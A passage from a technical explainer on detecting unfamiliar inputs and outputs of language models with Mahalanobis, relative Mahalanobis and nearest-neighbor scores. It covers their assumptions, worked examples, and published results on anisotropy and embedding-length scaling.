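Linderman and colleagues use a model that helps to decide when the cancellation is reasonable. In it, a new item may belong to an unseen class, whose mean comes from a Gaussian distribution of possible class means. If the known class means vary with covariance B, an item from an unseen class has covariance Σ + B, which is exactly the pooled covariance. They prove that the relative score closely tracks the log-odds of a known class against a new one when the classes have many examples and are far apart compared with their own spread.

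The relative score therefore tests for a new class that differs from the known classes in the ways they differ from each other. Requests to freeze a card could be such a class among banking requests, but French requests among English ones might not be, because known classes such as "transfer" and "balance" don't differ in language. French text stands out under the Mahalanobis score along the direction between English and French, and that direction cancels in the relative score.

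The directions that subtraction cancels can help detect OOD inputs. *WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) splits the embeddings of an ImageNet classifier into 1,000 directions that separate the classes and about as many remaining directions in which the class means coincide. A pooled background removes the remaining directions. Distance in those directions alone had an average AUROC of 0.866 over six OOD sources, as good as the full Mahalanobis score. By FPR95, the class-separating directions worked better than the remaining ones on three of the sources and worse on the other three.

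Losing the remainder does not always hurt detection. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the relative score depends on at most nine directions, but its far-OOD AUROC in Linderman and colleagues' tests was 0.924, compared with 0.902 for the Mahalanobis score.

### A background for text without classes

Summaries and other free text have no class labels, and there the pooled background fails completely. With a single class, K − 1 is zero. The class mean is the overall mean and the two covariances are the same matrix, so

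RMD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) − (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) = 0

for every text, from a perfect summary to gibberish.

In their 2022 study of summarization and translation, Ren and colleagues solved this by fitting the background Gaussian to different, much broader text. For the summarizer, they used 10,000 documents from C4, a large collection of English web pages, to match the 10,000 BBC articles in the reference set. For the translator, which works one sentence at a time, they used 100,000 English–French sentence pairs from ParaCrawl, also from the web. They report similar detection with C4 documents split into sentences. An input's relative score is its Mahalanobis distance to the reference Gaussian minus its distance to the web Gaussian.

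The score for outputs requires another choice, since web pages do not come with summaries. Ren and colleagues ran the summarizer on the C4 documents and fitted the background to the embeddings of whatever it wrote. The procedure has four steps:

1. Embed the human-written summaries in the reference set and fit a Gaussian to them.
2. Have the model summarize the background documents, embed these summaries and fit a second Gaussian.
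3. Embed the new output.
4. Subtract its distance to the second Gaussian from its distance to the first.

They give two reasons for using the model's own outputs as the background. It removes the need for paired data, and a model summarizing unfamiliar documents may write worse summaries, which contrast more sharply with the human-written ones. However, the two Gaussians then differ in who wrote the text as well as in its subject. Part of an output's score may reflect how much it reads like the model's writing instead of a journalist's, even when it summarizes a BBC article.

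With an external background, the two covariances come from different texts, so they can differ in any direction rather than in at most K − 1. The relative score had a higher AUROC than the Mahalanobis score on every OOD source tested except legal text. A high relative score now means that a text resembles general web text, or the model's summaries of it, more than it resembles the reference set.

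Ren and colleagues suggest reading a negative score as relatively familiar and a positive one as OOD. This is unreliable because the score omits the constant in the log likelihood ratio. Suppose embeddings have 512 entries, as in their translation model, and the background has the same mean as the reference set and twice its variance in every direction. The two densities are then equal at a score of 512 × log 2, or about 355, rather than at zero. No text scores below zero, and a typical reference text scores about 256, so the rule would label it OOD. Setting the threshold on known familiar texts avoids the problem, as it does for the Mahalanobis score.

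### When greater distance lowers the score

The external background introduces a new risk. Consider one direction in which the reference set has variance λ, the background has variance β, and both have a mean of 0. A text at position y contributes

y²/λ − y²/β = y² (1/λ − 1/β).

If the background varies more than the reference set in a given direction, the weight in parentheses is positive, and a more distant text scores higher. If the background varies less, the weight is negative and the score falls with distance. With λ = 4 and β = 1, a text 10 units out contributes 25 − 100 = −75, although it is five standard deviations from the center of the reference set. A text 20 units out contributes −300. In a sum over hundreds of directions, one such term can cancel clear signs of novelty in other directions.

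A pooled background cannot cause this, because its covariance Σ₀ = Σ + B has at least as much variance as Σ in every direction. A background fitted to an external corpus may have less variance than Σ in some directions.

The likelihood ratio explains this behavior. At 10 units, the text is five standard deviations from the mean of the reference Gaussian and ten from the mean of the background Gaussian. It is very improbable under both, but less so under the reference Gaussian, and the ratio depends only on how the two likelihoods compare.

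A background can be too narrow for several reasons. A team's approved outputs might be in English, French and Spanish while its background is the English-only C4. The direction that separates English from French would then have a large variance in the reference set and a small one in the background, and text in a fourth language that lies further out in that direction could score as extremely familiar. The output background could also be too narrow if the model's summaries are more uniform than the human-written ones, which is plausible for a model that produces stock sentences when it fails.

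A small background sample can produce the same effect even when the true variances are equal. As the previous section showed, 1,000 texts in 768 dimensions can yield an estimated variance of 0.015 in a direction where the true variance is 1. If the reference variance were estimated accurately at 1, the weight in that direction would be 1 − 1/0.015, or about −66. Ren and colleagues used samples of equal size for the two Gaussians, which at least avoids this lopsided error.

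Negative weights are easy to find before scoring any text. For any two invertible covariance matrices, there is a set of directions along which neither the reference set nor the background has correlations, and the operator can compare the two variances in each direction. Negative weighting might explain why the legal text scored below chance in the 2022 tests, but the results don't establish this. Ren and colleagues point instead to the text's vocabulary, since nearly half its distinct words also occur in the translator's training data.

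### The link to logistic regression

If the two Gaussians have the same covariance Σ, the squared terms cancel and the relative score becomes a weighted sum of the embedding's entries:

RMD(z) = 2 (μ₀ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ z + a constant.

This is the form of a logistic regression, a classifier that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. With equally many reference and background texts, the log-odds that a text comes from the background are half the relative score. Ren and colleagues derive this link and train the classifier directly on the two sets of embeddings, using its log-odds as a novelty score.

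Logistic regression adjusts its weights to separate the two sets as well as possible, without assuming that either set is Gaussian, while the relative score derives its weights from the fitted means and covariances. The relative score also normally allows the covariances to differ, which adds the squared terms and lets the boundary between the two sets curve. In the 2022 summarization tests, the relative score placed near-OOD texts between familiar and far-OOD ones, while the classifier's scores for near and far texts largely overlapped.

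Both methods share a weakness with any two-class classifier, which assigns one of its classes even to text that resembles neither. Suppose that in one direction the reference set has mean 0, the background has mean 2 and both have variance 1. The relative score is then y² − (y − 2)² = 4y − 4. A typical reference text at 0 scores −4. A text at −20 is 20 standard deviations from the reference mean and has a Mahalanobis score of 400, but its relative score is −84. It ranks as far more familiar than the typical text because it lies on the side away from the background.

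## How does nearest-neighbor distance work without a fitted distribution?

The Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis scores summarize the reference set with means and covariance matrices, so they are unreliable when these describe it poorly. The k-nearest-neighbor method keeps every reference embedding, so a text far from all of them scores high in whatever direction it lies.

### The algorithm

Statisticians have long used nearest-neighbor distances to find outliers in tables of data. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied them to the embeddings of image classifiers. Their procedure works the same way for text:

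1. Divide each reference embedding by its length, so that every vector has length 1. The embedding (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
2. Store all the scaled embeddings.
3. Embed and scale the new text, compute its Euclidean (straight-line) distance to every stored embedding, and sort the distances. The k-th smallest, rₖ, is the score.
4. Flag the text if rₖ exceeds a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar texts.

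The familiar texts used to set the threshold must not be in the stored set, because a stored text is its own nearest neighbor at a distance of 0. The score doesn't need class labels, OOD examples or an inverse matrix, so it works even when there are fewer reference texts than dimensions. However, the operator has to store and search the whole reference set.

When embeddings are scaled to unit length, the squared Euclidean distance between two of them is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Ranking neighbors by Euclidean distance is therefore the same as ranking them by cosine similarity, and every Euclidean distance lies between 0 and 2.

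In Sun and colleagues' tests, the method depended on this scaling. When ImageNet photographs were the familiar data, FPR95 was 0.385 with scaling and about 0.99 without it. Familiar images had longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, so two familiar images could be far apart because their embeddings were long.

### Image results from 2022

The main comparison tested both scores on the same networks. Some networks had ordinary classifier training, and others had contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in the embedding space and pushes other images away. The results are averages over five out-of-distribution image collections for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

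| Familiar images, training | Mahalanobis FPR95 | kNN FPR95 | Mahalanobis AUROC | kNN AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.379 | 0.292 | 0.865 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.874 | 0.547 | 0.555 | 0.844 |
| ImageNet, contrastive | 0.632 | 0.385 | 0.801 | 0.909 |

The averages hide large differences between OOD sources. For the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the Mahalanobis score was far better than the nearest-neighbor score at detecting house numbers (FPR95 of 0.092 against 0.280) but far worse on photographs of places (0.835 against 0.478).

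The nearest-neighbor distance also had little advantage over scores that use only the classifier's outputs, unless the network had contrastive training. On ImageNet with ordinary training, the energy score, which is one of these, had a slightly higher AUROC (0.862) and a slightly worse FPR95 (0.584). *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2023) reports similar near-OOD results. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, AUROC was 0.789 for the Mahalanobis score, 0.879 for the nearest-neighbor distance and 0.887 for the energy score.

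#### Choosing k

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. When they kept a random 1% of the ImageNet reference images, the best k fell from 1,000 to 10, and FPR95 barely changed, from 0.385 to 0.392. The best k therefore seems to scale with the size of the reference set, and was between 0.1% and 0.4% of it in these tests. Extrapolating from these image results to 1,000 approved outputs would give a k between 1 and 4, which would make the score depend on only a few texts. Averaging the distances to the k nearest neighbors worked about as well as using the k-th distance alone.

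### A density estimate without a Gaussian

The distance to the k-th neighbor is also an estimate of probability density. Draw a ball around the new embedding z, just large enough to contain k of the n reference embeddings, so that its radius is rₖ. The share of reference texts inside the ball is k/n. If the density p is roughly constant within the ball, that share should be close to p(z) times the ball's volume. A ball of radius r in d dimensions has volume V r^d, where V = π^(d/2)/Γ(d/2 + 1) is the volume of a ball of radius 1 and Γ extends the factorial to fractions. Solving for the density gives

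p(z) ≈ k / (n V rₖ^d).

Since k, n and V are the same for every text, sorting texts by rₖ ranks them from most to least probable. The Mahalanobis score does the same when a single Gaussian describes the reference set. It relies on a Gaussian fitted to the whole set, whereas the nearest-neighbor estimate uses only the k closest texts.

The estimate is accurate only when k is large and k/n is small. If k is small, the count is noisy, with a relative error of about 1/√k. When the ball contains a large share of the reference set, the density varies within it and the estimate blurs local detail. Embeddings of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, which has one dimension fewer than the surrounding space, so the exponent becomes d − 1.

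Ranking texts by density alone is right only under an assumption about how unfamiliar texts are distributed. Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding rₖ matches the best possible classifier, given the estimated density, if OOD items are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense region. The relative Mahalanobis score replaces this uniform background with a second Gaussian.

### Why high dimensions flatten the distances

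By the density formula, the radius is proportional to p^(−1/d). In two dimensions, a thousandfold drop in density makes the radius about 32 times as large. In 768 dimensions, the same drop increases the radius by only 0.9%.

This flattening doesn't by itself spoil the ranking, because the order of the texts is unchanged and the random variation in rₖ shrinks by the same factor. The problem is the size of the ball. Ghosal and colleagues consider 50,000 points spread evenly over a cube with 2,048 dimensions. A smaller cube that contains ten of the points on average must have edges 0.9958 times as long as the full cube's. The "neighborhood" then spans nearly the entire range of every entry, so its density reflects almost the whole reference set and is a poor measure of the density around the new text.

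Distances between random points become nearly equal in high dimensions. If two embeddings have 768 independent entries with variance 1, the distance between them averages about 39 with a standard deviation of about 1. The nearest of many reference texts is then only slightly closer than the farthest.

#### Intrinsic dimension

Embeddings are spread unevenly over their dimensions. Similarly, a crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but its surface is two-dimensional. The intrinsic dimension of a set of embeddings is the number b for which the count of points within a small radius r grows like r^b. For example, b is 2 if doubling the radius quadruples the number of neighbors. When the embeddings lie on a smooth surface, b is the dimension of that surface, and it replaces d in the density formula.

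How strongly the radius responds to density therefore depends on b rather than on the number of coordinates in the vector. For b = 20, a thousandfold fall in density raises the radius by about 41% instead of 0.9%.

Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of text embeddings are far below the stored dimension. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) generated thousands of variations of a single medical text and measured the intrinsic dimension of their 768-dimensional embeddings. It was between 4 and 32 for variations generated by Llama-3.2-1B, and between 10 and 21 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. A varied reference set would presumably have a higher intrinsic dimension than rewrites of one text. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that keeping only the first quarter of an embedding's entries reduced performance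 very little on tasks such as search and classification, which suggests that many entries are redundant.

The estimated intrinsic dimension depends on the layer and the estimator. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) found a phase of high intrinsic dimension inside all five language models it examined. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025), a common estimator based on the distances to the two nearest neighbors did not order RoBERTa embeddings consistently with the others. These estimates are good enough to show that b is much smaller than 768, but too rough to predict how well a detector will work.

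Direct tests of nearest-neighbor detection in high dimensions have given mixed results. Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, applied the k-th-neighbor distance to ordinary data tables. AUROC was about 0.98 on two tables with 30 and 33 columns, but between 0.54 and 0.68 on four tables with 500 to 4,970 columns. The tables also differ in ways other than width. In image segmentation, *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) found that nearest-neighbor distances did not all converge to a single value. Reducing the embedding size helped one network considerably, but another worked best with its original embedding size.

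Ghosal and colleagues reduced the problem by training an image classifier to base each decision on a quarter of its 342 embedding entries. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the nearest-neighbor FPR95 fell from 0.472 to 0.313. Keeping only 5% of the entries worked less well, since a very small subset loses information that separates familiar from unfamiliar images. This requires retraining the network, which teams using someone else's language model usually cannot do.

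### What the method still assumes

Avoiding a fitted distribution removes the Gaussian assumption but leaves others.

The method's most basic assumption is that distance tracks meaning. Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, looked up nearest neighbors in the embeddings of BERT-tiny, a transformer with only about four million parameters that they had fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage. For one question, the average distances to neighbors with the same answer and with the opposite answer were nearly identical, at 0.16 to 0.17. They note that neighbors in such models often share phrasing, topic or logical structure. Two texts can share all of these and still make opposite claims. The example shows that the assumption can fail, but not how often it fails in larger models.

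Euclidean distance also weights all directions equally, whereas the Mahalanobis score gives more weight to low-variance directions. If an embedding's other entries vary a lot from text to text, a small shift along a low-variance direction adds little to the Euclidean distance by comparison. The nearest-neighbor distance can therefore fail to reveal a small, consistent change that never occurs in the reference set.

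The reference set also has to cover what is normal. If a support team stores only the answers it approved in January, a routine answer about an April tax deadline may have no close neighbors. Even with good coverage, texts at the edge of the familiar region tend to score high because most of their neighbors lie on one side. Gu and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the method wrongly flags normal points only near the edge. In their simulation, as a cluster of five anomalies moved closer, the method wrongly flagged more normal points near the edge.

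Finally, the reference set must contain few bad examples. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 approved outputs are near-copies of the same faulty answer that a reviewer missed. With k = 10, another copy scores as highly familiar because its ten nearest neighbors are all very close. The distance becomes large only at k = 21, because the twenty-first neighbor is a different text. Gu and colleagues' guarantee holds only if k/n exceeds the share of bad examples, here 2%. The k/n values that worked best on images were much lower, at 0.1% to 0.4%, and a larger k also makes small legitimate groups look unfamiliar. Cleaning the reference set allows a smaller k. Vellore and Jha, for example, kept only training examples that their model had classified correctly.

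### The three scores on the same points

A small example shows how the scores disagree. One class has reference embeddings at (3 ± √2, 0) and (3, ±√2), and the other is its mirror image around (−3, 0). The class means are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and within each class the two entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1. With the classes pooled, the first entry has variance 10 and the second still has variance 1. The table gives the scores of three new texts, using k = 1 and unscaled embeddings for the nearest-neighbor distance.

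| New text | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest-neighbor distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), midway between the classes | 9 | 9 | 1.59 |
| (3, 4), directly above one class | 16 | −0.9 | 2.59 |
| (3, 0), at a class mean | 0 | −0.9 | 1.41 |

Each reference point has a Mahalanobis score of 2, a relative score between −0.9 and about 1.7, and a distance of 2 to the nearest other reference point. Compared with these values, the Mahalanobis score flags both (0, 0) and (3, 4). The relative score flags only (0, 0). With two classes, it depends only on the direction that separates them, so it gives (3, 4) the same score as the class mean. The nearest-neighbor distance flags (3, 4) but misses (0, 0), because the gap between the classes is narrow compared with the spacing of the reference points.

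More reference texts would change that result. All eight reference points lie on two circles of radius √2. If hundreds of points were spaced evenly around those circles, the means and covariances would stay the same, and so would both Mahalanobis scores. The nearest-neighbor distances of the three new texts would hardly change, but the reference points would be much closer together, so all three texts would stand out. Even (3, 0) would stand out, although it has the lowest possible Mahalanobis score, because no reference text is near it. Gu and colleagues simulated a similar case, with anomalies at the center of a ring of normal points, and nearest-neighbor methods detected them easily.

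A poor choice of k can reverse the ranking. With the original eight points and k = 5, the class mean at (3, 0) scores 4.59 and the gap at (0, 0) scores 3.32. Each class has only four members, so the fifth neighbor of (3, 0) belongs to the other class.

Scaling embeddings to unit length changes the results again. The point (0, 0) has no direction, so it can't be scaled. The point (3, 0) becomes (1, 0), where two scaled reference points lie, so its nearest-neighbor distance falls to 0. A text at (30, 0) also gets a distance of 0, although its Mahalanobis score is 729.

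## Do transformer features meet the scores' assumptions?

The Mahalanobis score assumes that the embeddings of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Without class labels, it also assumes that the reference embeddings form a single cluster. The relative score makes the same assumptions and needs a second Gaussian for the background. The nearest-neighbor distance doesn't make these assumptions, but it treats all directions as equally important. Transformer embeddings can violate each of these assumptions. The most detailed tests of the Gaussian assumptions use image classifiers, many of them transformers, while the evidence on whether directions are equally important comes from language models.

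### Gaussian shape

Müller and Hein compared two image transformers with similar accuracy on ImageNet photographs. SwinV2 classified 87.1% correctly, and a vision transformer (ViT) trained with augreg, a tuned mix of image distortions and regularization, classified 84.5% correctly. But the Mahalanobis score did worse on SwinV2, with an FPR95 of 0.582 on a set of unfamiliar photographs, compared with 0.313 for the ViT. Müller and Hein looked for the cause in the lengths of the embeddings, also called feature norms.

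If embeddings are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, their squared length has a known average and variance:

average = ‖μ‖² + the sum of λᵢ, variance = the sum of (2λᵢ² + 4μᵢ²λᵢ),

where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ and μᵢ is the mean's position along each eigenvector. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the squared length misses its average by ε or more is at most the variance divided by ε². In many dimensions, this makes the lengths nearly constant. With 1,024 entries of mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, so about 95% of embeddings have a length between 30.6 and 33.4.

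Gaussian embeddings vary more in length when a few directions hold most of the variance, so Müller and Hein drew artificial embeddings from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2's embeddings of the training images. The artificial embeddings' lengths varied little around their averages, while the real ones varied much more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails (more extreme values than a Gaussian allows). The augreg ViT's lengths behaved roughly as the Gaussian model predicts.

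Quantile plots along individual directions supported the same conclusion. Müller and Hein subtracted the class mean from every training embedding, projected the result onto a chosen direction and divided by the standard deviation along that direction. They then plotted the sorted values against those expected from a standard normal distribution. Gaussian data would fall on the diagonal. SwinV2 and DeiT3, another image transformer, departed strongly from the diagonal in all three directions shown, with much heavier tails than a Gaussian. The augreg ViT stayed close to the diagonal.

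Heavy tails distort the score in two ways. Suppose that 99% of the reference embeddings have a variance of 1 along some direction and the other 1% have a variance of 100. The fitted variance is then 1.99. An unfamiliar text shifted by 3 along that direction adds 9/1.99, or about 4.5, to its score instead of 9, so it is harder to detect. A typical text from the extreme 1% adds about 50 and looks unfamiliar, although it comes from the reference set.

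### One covariance for every class

To test the shared covariance, Müller and Hein compared each class's own covariance Σₜ with the shared matrix Σ. They first rescaled the embeddings so that the shared variance was 1 in every direction. They then computed how far the class's variance was from 1 in a random direction, squared the difference, and averaged over all directions and classes. For one class, the average over directions is

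[2 tr(A²) + tr(A)²] / [d(d + 2)], where A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σₜ − Σ) Σ^(−1/2),

d is the number of dimensions and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If a class's variance were 50% too large in every direction, the result would be 0.5² = 0.25. SwinV2's value was 0.26, so its classes typically missed the shared variance by about half. The augreg ViT's value was 0.05, a typical miss of about 22%.

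### When length decides the score

In SwinV2, an image's Mahalanobis score depended heavily on the length of its embedding. Longer embeddings received higher scores, whether or not the images were familiar.

Müller and Hein confirmed this by multiplying the embeddings of unfamiliar photographs by a constant and leaving the familiar ones unchanged. The score detected every unfamiliar photograph when the constant was 2, but none when it was 0.5 or even 0, which turns their embeddings into the zero vector.

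A simplified case with one class shows how this can happen. If the class mean has length 10 and the embeddings' lengths have a standard deviation of 4, the zero vector is 2.5 standard deviations away along the direction of the mean, which adds 2.5² = 6.25 to its score. In every other direction, the zero vector is exactly at the mean and its score doesn't increase, whereas a typical familiar embedding's score increases by about 1 per direction. In 1,024 dimensions, the zero vector would score 6.25 and a typical familiar embedding about 1,024.

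This is a practical problem because some meaningless inputs produce short embeddings. On ten of 17 kinds of synthetic images, such as noise and single colors, the Mahalanobis score on SwinV2 had an FPR95 of at least 0.1. Length alone does not work as a novelty score either. Sun and colleagues found longer embeddings for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, but Müller and Hein often found the opposite for natural photographs.

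### Dividing by length

Their fix, Mahalanobis++, divides every embedding by its length before computing the class means, the covariance and the score. Sun and colleagues used the same scaling for nearest neighbors. After scaling, the quantile plots for SwinV2 and DeiT3 moved closer to the diagonal, and the scores depended much less on the original length. SwinV2's FPR95 on the photographs in the first comparison fell from 0.582 to 0.313, the same as the augreg ViT's without scaling. None of the 17 synthetic tests failed after scaling.

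The table shows the mismatch between class variances and the shared variance for six classifiers, together with the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images.

| Classifier | Variance mismatch, original | Variance mismatch, scaled | FPR95, original | FPR95, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.416 | 0.267 |
| DeiT3 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.398 | 0.325 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.250 | 0.210 |
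| ViT, CLIP pretraining | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.432 | 0.281 |
| ViT, augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.542 | 0.382 |
| ViT, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.257 | 0.283 |

Across 44 ImageNet classifiers, scaling the embeddings lowered the Mahalanobis score's average FPR95 from 0.425 to 0.349 and improved results for 41 classifiers. The relative Mahalanobis score improved less, from 0.418 to 0.389 on average, with better results for 39 classifiers. The nearest-neighbor distance, which already used scaled embeddings, averaged 0.489.

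The variance mismatch does not fully explain the differences in FPR95, since ConvNeXtV2 had a much larger mismatch than the augreg2 model but less than half its FPR95. Scaling discards any information in the embeddings' length. For the augreg ViT, whose embeddings were already close to Gaussian, scaling raised FPR95 from 0.257 to 0.283.

The augreg and augreg2 models have the same architecture and were fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, but with different learning rates and image distortions. The augreg2 model classifies more accurately, but its embeddings vary widely in length and its original FPR95 was more than twice as high. An operator therefore cannot tell from architecture or accuracy whether the Gaussian assumptions hold. The operator can check them by comparing the lengths of real embeddings with those drawn from the fitted Gaussian, which requires no unfamiliar data.

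All 44 networks classify images, so the size of these gains is weak evidence about text. In language models, a few extreme entries can account for most of an embedding's length, which changes the effect of the scaling.

### Several clusters in free text

In the banking example, a single Gaussian gave its lowest score to a request in the gap between two classes. To check for such gaps in a translation model for French, an appendix to *Rainproof* shows two plots, one with German as the unfamiliar language and one with Spanish. The plots project the encoder's embeddings onto the two directions with the largest variance and mark the mean used by the Mahalanobis score. The embeddings form several clusters, and the gaps between them also exist in the full embedding space, because a projection can hide a gap but cannot create one. A text between the clusters could lie near the marked mean and score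 low, but the appendix does not measure how often this happens.

Clusters also make the score less sensitive to texts outside the gap between them. If the reference set has two equal clusters centered at −10 and 10 along one direction, each with a variance of 1, the variance of the whole set is 101. A text at 15 is five standard deviations from the nearer cluster, which would add 25 to its score if the clusters were separate classes. With a single Gaussian fitted to the whole set, it adds only 15²/101, about 2.2. The text can still stand out along other directions. In *Rainproof*'s translation tests, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.92 when the language changed and 0.78 when only the subject area changed.

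#### Mixtures of Gaussians

A mixture model gives each cluster its own Gaussian. The density of an embedding is then

p(z) = w₁p₁(z) + w₂p₂(z) + … + wₘpₘ(z),

where pⱼ is the density of the j-th Gaussian and wⱼ is its share of the reference set. The novelty score is −log p(z). Fitting usually alternates between two steps:

1. Compute the probability that each reference text came from each Gaussian.
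2. Re-estimate the Gaussians' means, covariances and shares, counting each text in proportion to those probabilities.

With a Gaussian mixture, the operator has to choose the number of Gaussians. Each Gaussian needs its own covariance matrix, which worsens the shortage of reference texts. With ten clusters of 100 texts, each cluster has too few texts to estimate a covariance matrix in 768 dimensions. A Gaussian can also shrink onto a few nearly identical texts and give them an extremely high density. According to Müller and Hein, mixtures have worked on small image problems when researchers also changed the network's training, but attempts to apply them to existing ImageNet classifiers have not succeeded.

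Clustering the embeddings and computing the ordinary Mahalanobis score with the clusters as classes takes less computation. This needs only one covariance matrix, but it again assumes that all clusters have the same covariance.

### Entries that dominate the distance

Clusters and heavy tails don't violate the assumptions of the nearest-neighbor distance. But the distance weights all directions equally, so the entries that vary most influence it most. For example, in a 768-dimensional embedding with independent Gaussian entries, if one entry holds a tenth of the total variance and the others share the rest equally, that entry accounts for about 90% of the variation in squared distance between random texts.

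Embeddings that spread unevenly over directions are called anisotropic. A common measure of anisotropy is the average cosine similarity of random pairs, which is 0 when the embeddings spread evenly around the origin. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) shows that the cosines of evenly spread embeddings typically get closer to 0 as the number of dimensions grows. In 768 dimensions, only about one random pair in 20 would have a cosine above 0.06, so even an average of 0.2 would indicate strong anisotropy.

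Timkey and van Schijndel (*All Bark and No Bite*, 2021) traced anisotropy to a few "rogue" dimensions. They compared 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all of which have 768-dimensional hidden states. In XLNet's eleventh layer, the average cosine similarity between paired tokens was 0.981, and one dimension contributed more than 99% of it. In the twelfth and final layer, one dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

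An entry with a large constant value raises every cosine but hardly affects which tokens are most similar, and it cancels out in Euclidean distances. An entry that varies a lot affects the ranking. To separate the two effects, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the entries that contributed most to the cosine and measured how much of the variance in the original similarities the remaining entries explained.

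| Model and layer | Explained after deleting 1 entry | Explained after deleting 3 entries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In these late layers, one to three of the 768 entries largely determined which tokens looked alike. The results for Euclidean distance were similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel set one entry at a time to zero, these rogue entries were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions. The rogue entries correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation, so a nearest-neighbor search on such hidden states could match tokens by those features rather than by meaning. An embedding that averages a text's hidden states may be less affected, because averaging dampens differences that vary from token to token, though it does not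 remove those that persist through the text.

Newer measurements cover larger models and whole sentences. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compares 19 models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on seven datasets of sentence pairs labeled for similarity, paraphrase or inference. It calls a model crowded if a single entry holds more than 1% of the total variance. The nine crowded models were E5-Mistral and all the plain language models except multilingual BERT. Most models trained to produce embeddings were not crowded. By the calculation above, an entry with 1% of the variance accounts for only about 7% of the variation in squared distance, so crowding at the cutoff would be mild, but the problem would grow quickly above it.

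In the crowded models, measures that limit the influence of extreme entries agreed better with the labels than cosine did. Comparing the rank order of the entries, for example, raised the correlation by 0.053 on average. In the other models, the best alternative improved on cosine by only 0.001. These were similarity tasks, so they don't directly measure how well nearest neighbors detect unfamiliar text. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) also found that certain outlier entries made it harder to find similar sentences in another language.

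A team that scores outputs with the hidden states of the model that wrote them should expect crowding, because that model is a plain language model, not one trained for embeddings. How a model condenses a text into one vector can also matter. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, a non-transformer language model that keeps a running internal state as it reads. Across ten unrelated sentences, the final states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, while the averaged token vectors had an average of 0.453.

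#### Repairs and their side effects

Dividing embeddings by their length does not solve this problem. Parupudi's results barely changed when every vector had length 1, because scaling changes an embedding's length but not its direction. Deleting the directions with the most variance restored most of what cosine had lost in the crowded models and changed little in the others. However, this also removes any useful information in those directions.

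Standardization keeps every entry, subtracting its mean over the reference set and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that cosine similarity agreed better with human judgments of word similarity after this step. A small reference set is enough because standardization needs only one mean and one variance per entry. However, it gives an entry that contains only noise as much weight as any other.

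The Mahalanobis score does not depend on the scale of individual embedding entries. Multiplying one entry of every embedding by 100 and refitting the Gaussian would leave all the scores unchanged, because that entry's variance and squared deviations from the mean would grow by the same factor. Standardizing the entries first would not change the scores either.

Mahalanobis++ loses this immunity because it divides each embedding by its length before fitting the covariance. In XLNet's final layer, the 767 ordinary entries together have a length of about 21, while the rogue entry has a value of about 180. The total length is about 181, so dividing by it is almost the same as dividing by the rogue entry. If that entry depends on punctuation, all the others will too after scaling. Standardizing the entries first prevents one from dominating the length, but Müller and Hein's results are for embeddings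 scaled without this step.

### Fits that resist extreme values

Robust density estimation keeps the Gaussian but fits it to the central part of the reference set. A standard technique is the minimum covariance determinant, which looks for a subset of the texts, such as 75% of them, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant and therefore the tightest spread. The usual algorithm has four steps:

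1. Draw a random subset and fit a Gaussian to it.
2. Compute the Mahalanobis score of every reference text under this Gaussian.
3. Keep the 75% with the lowest scores and refit.
4. Repeat until the subset stops changing, then try other random starts and keep the tightest result.

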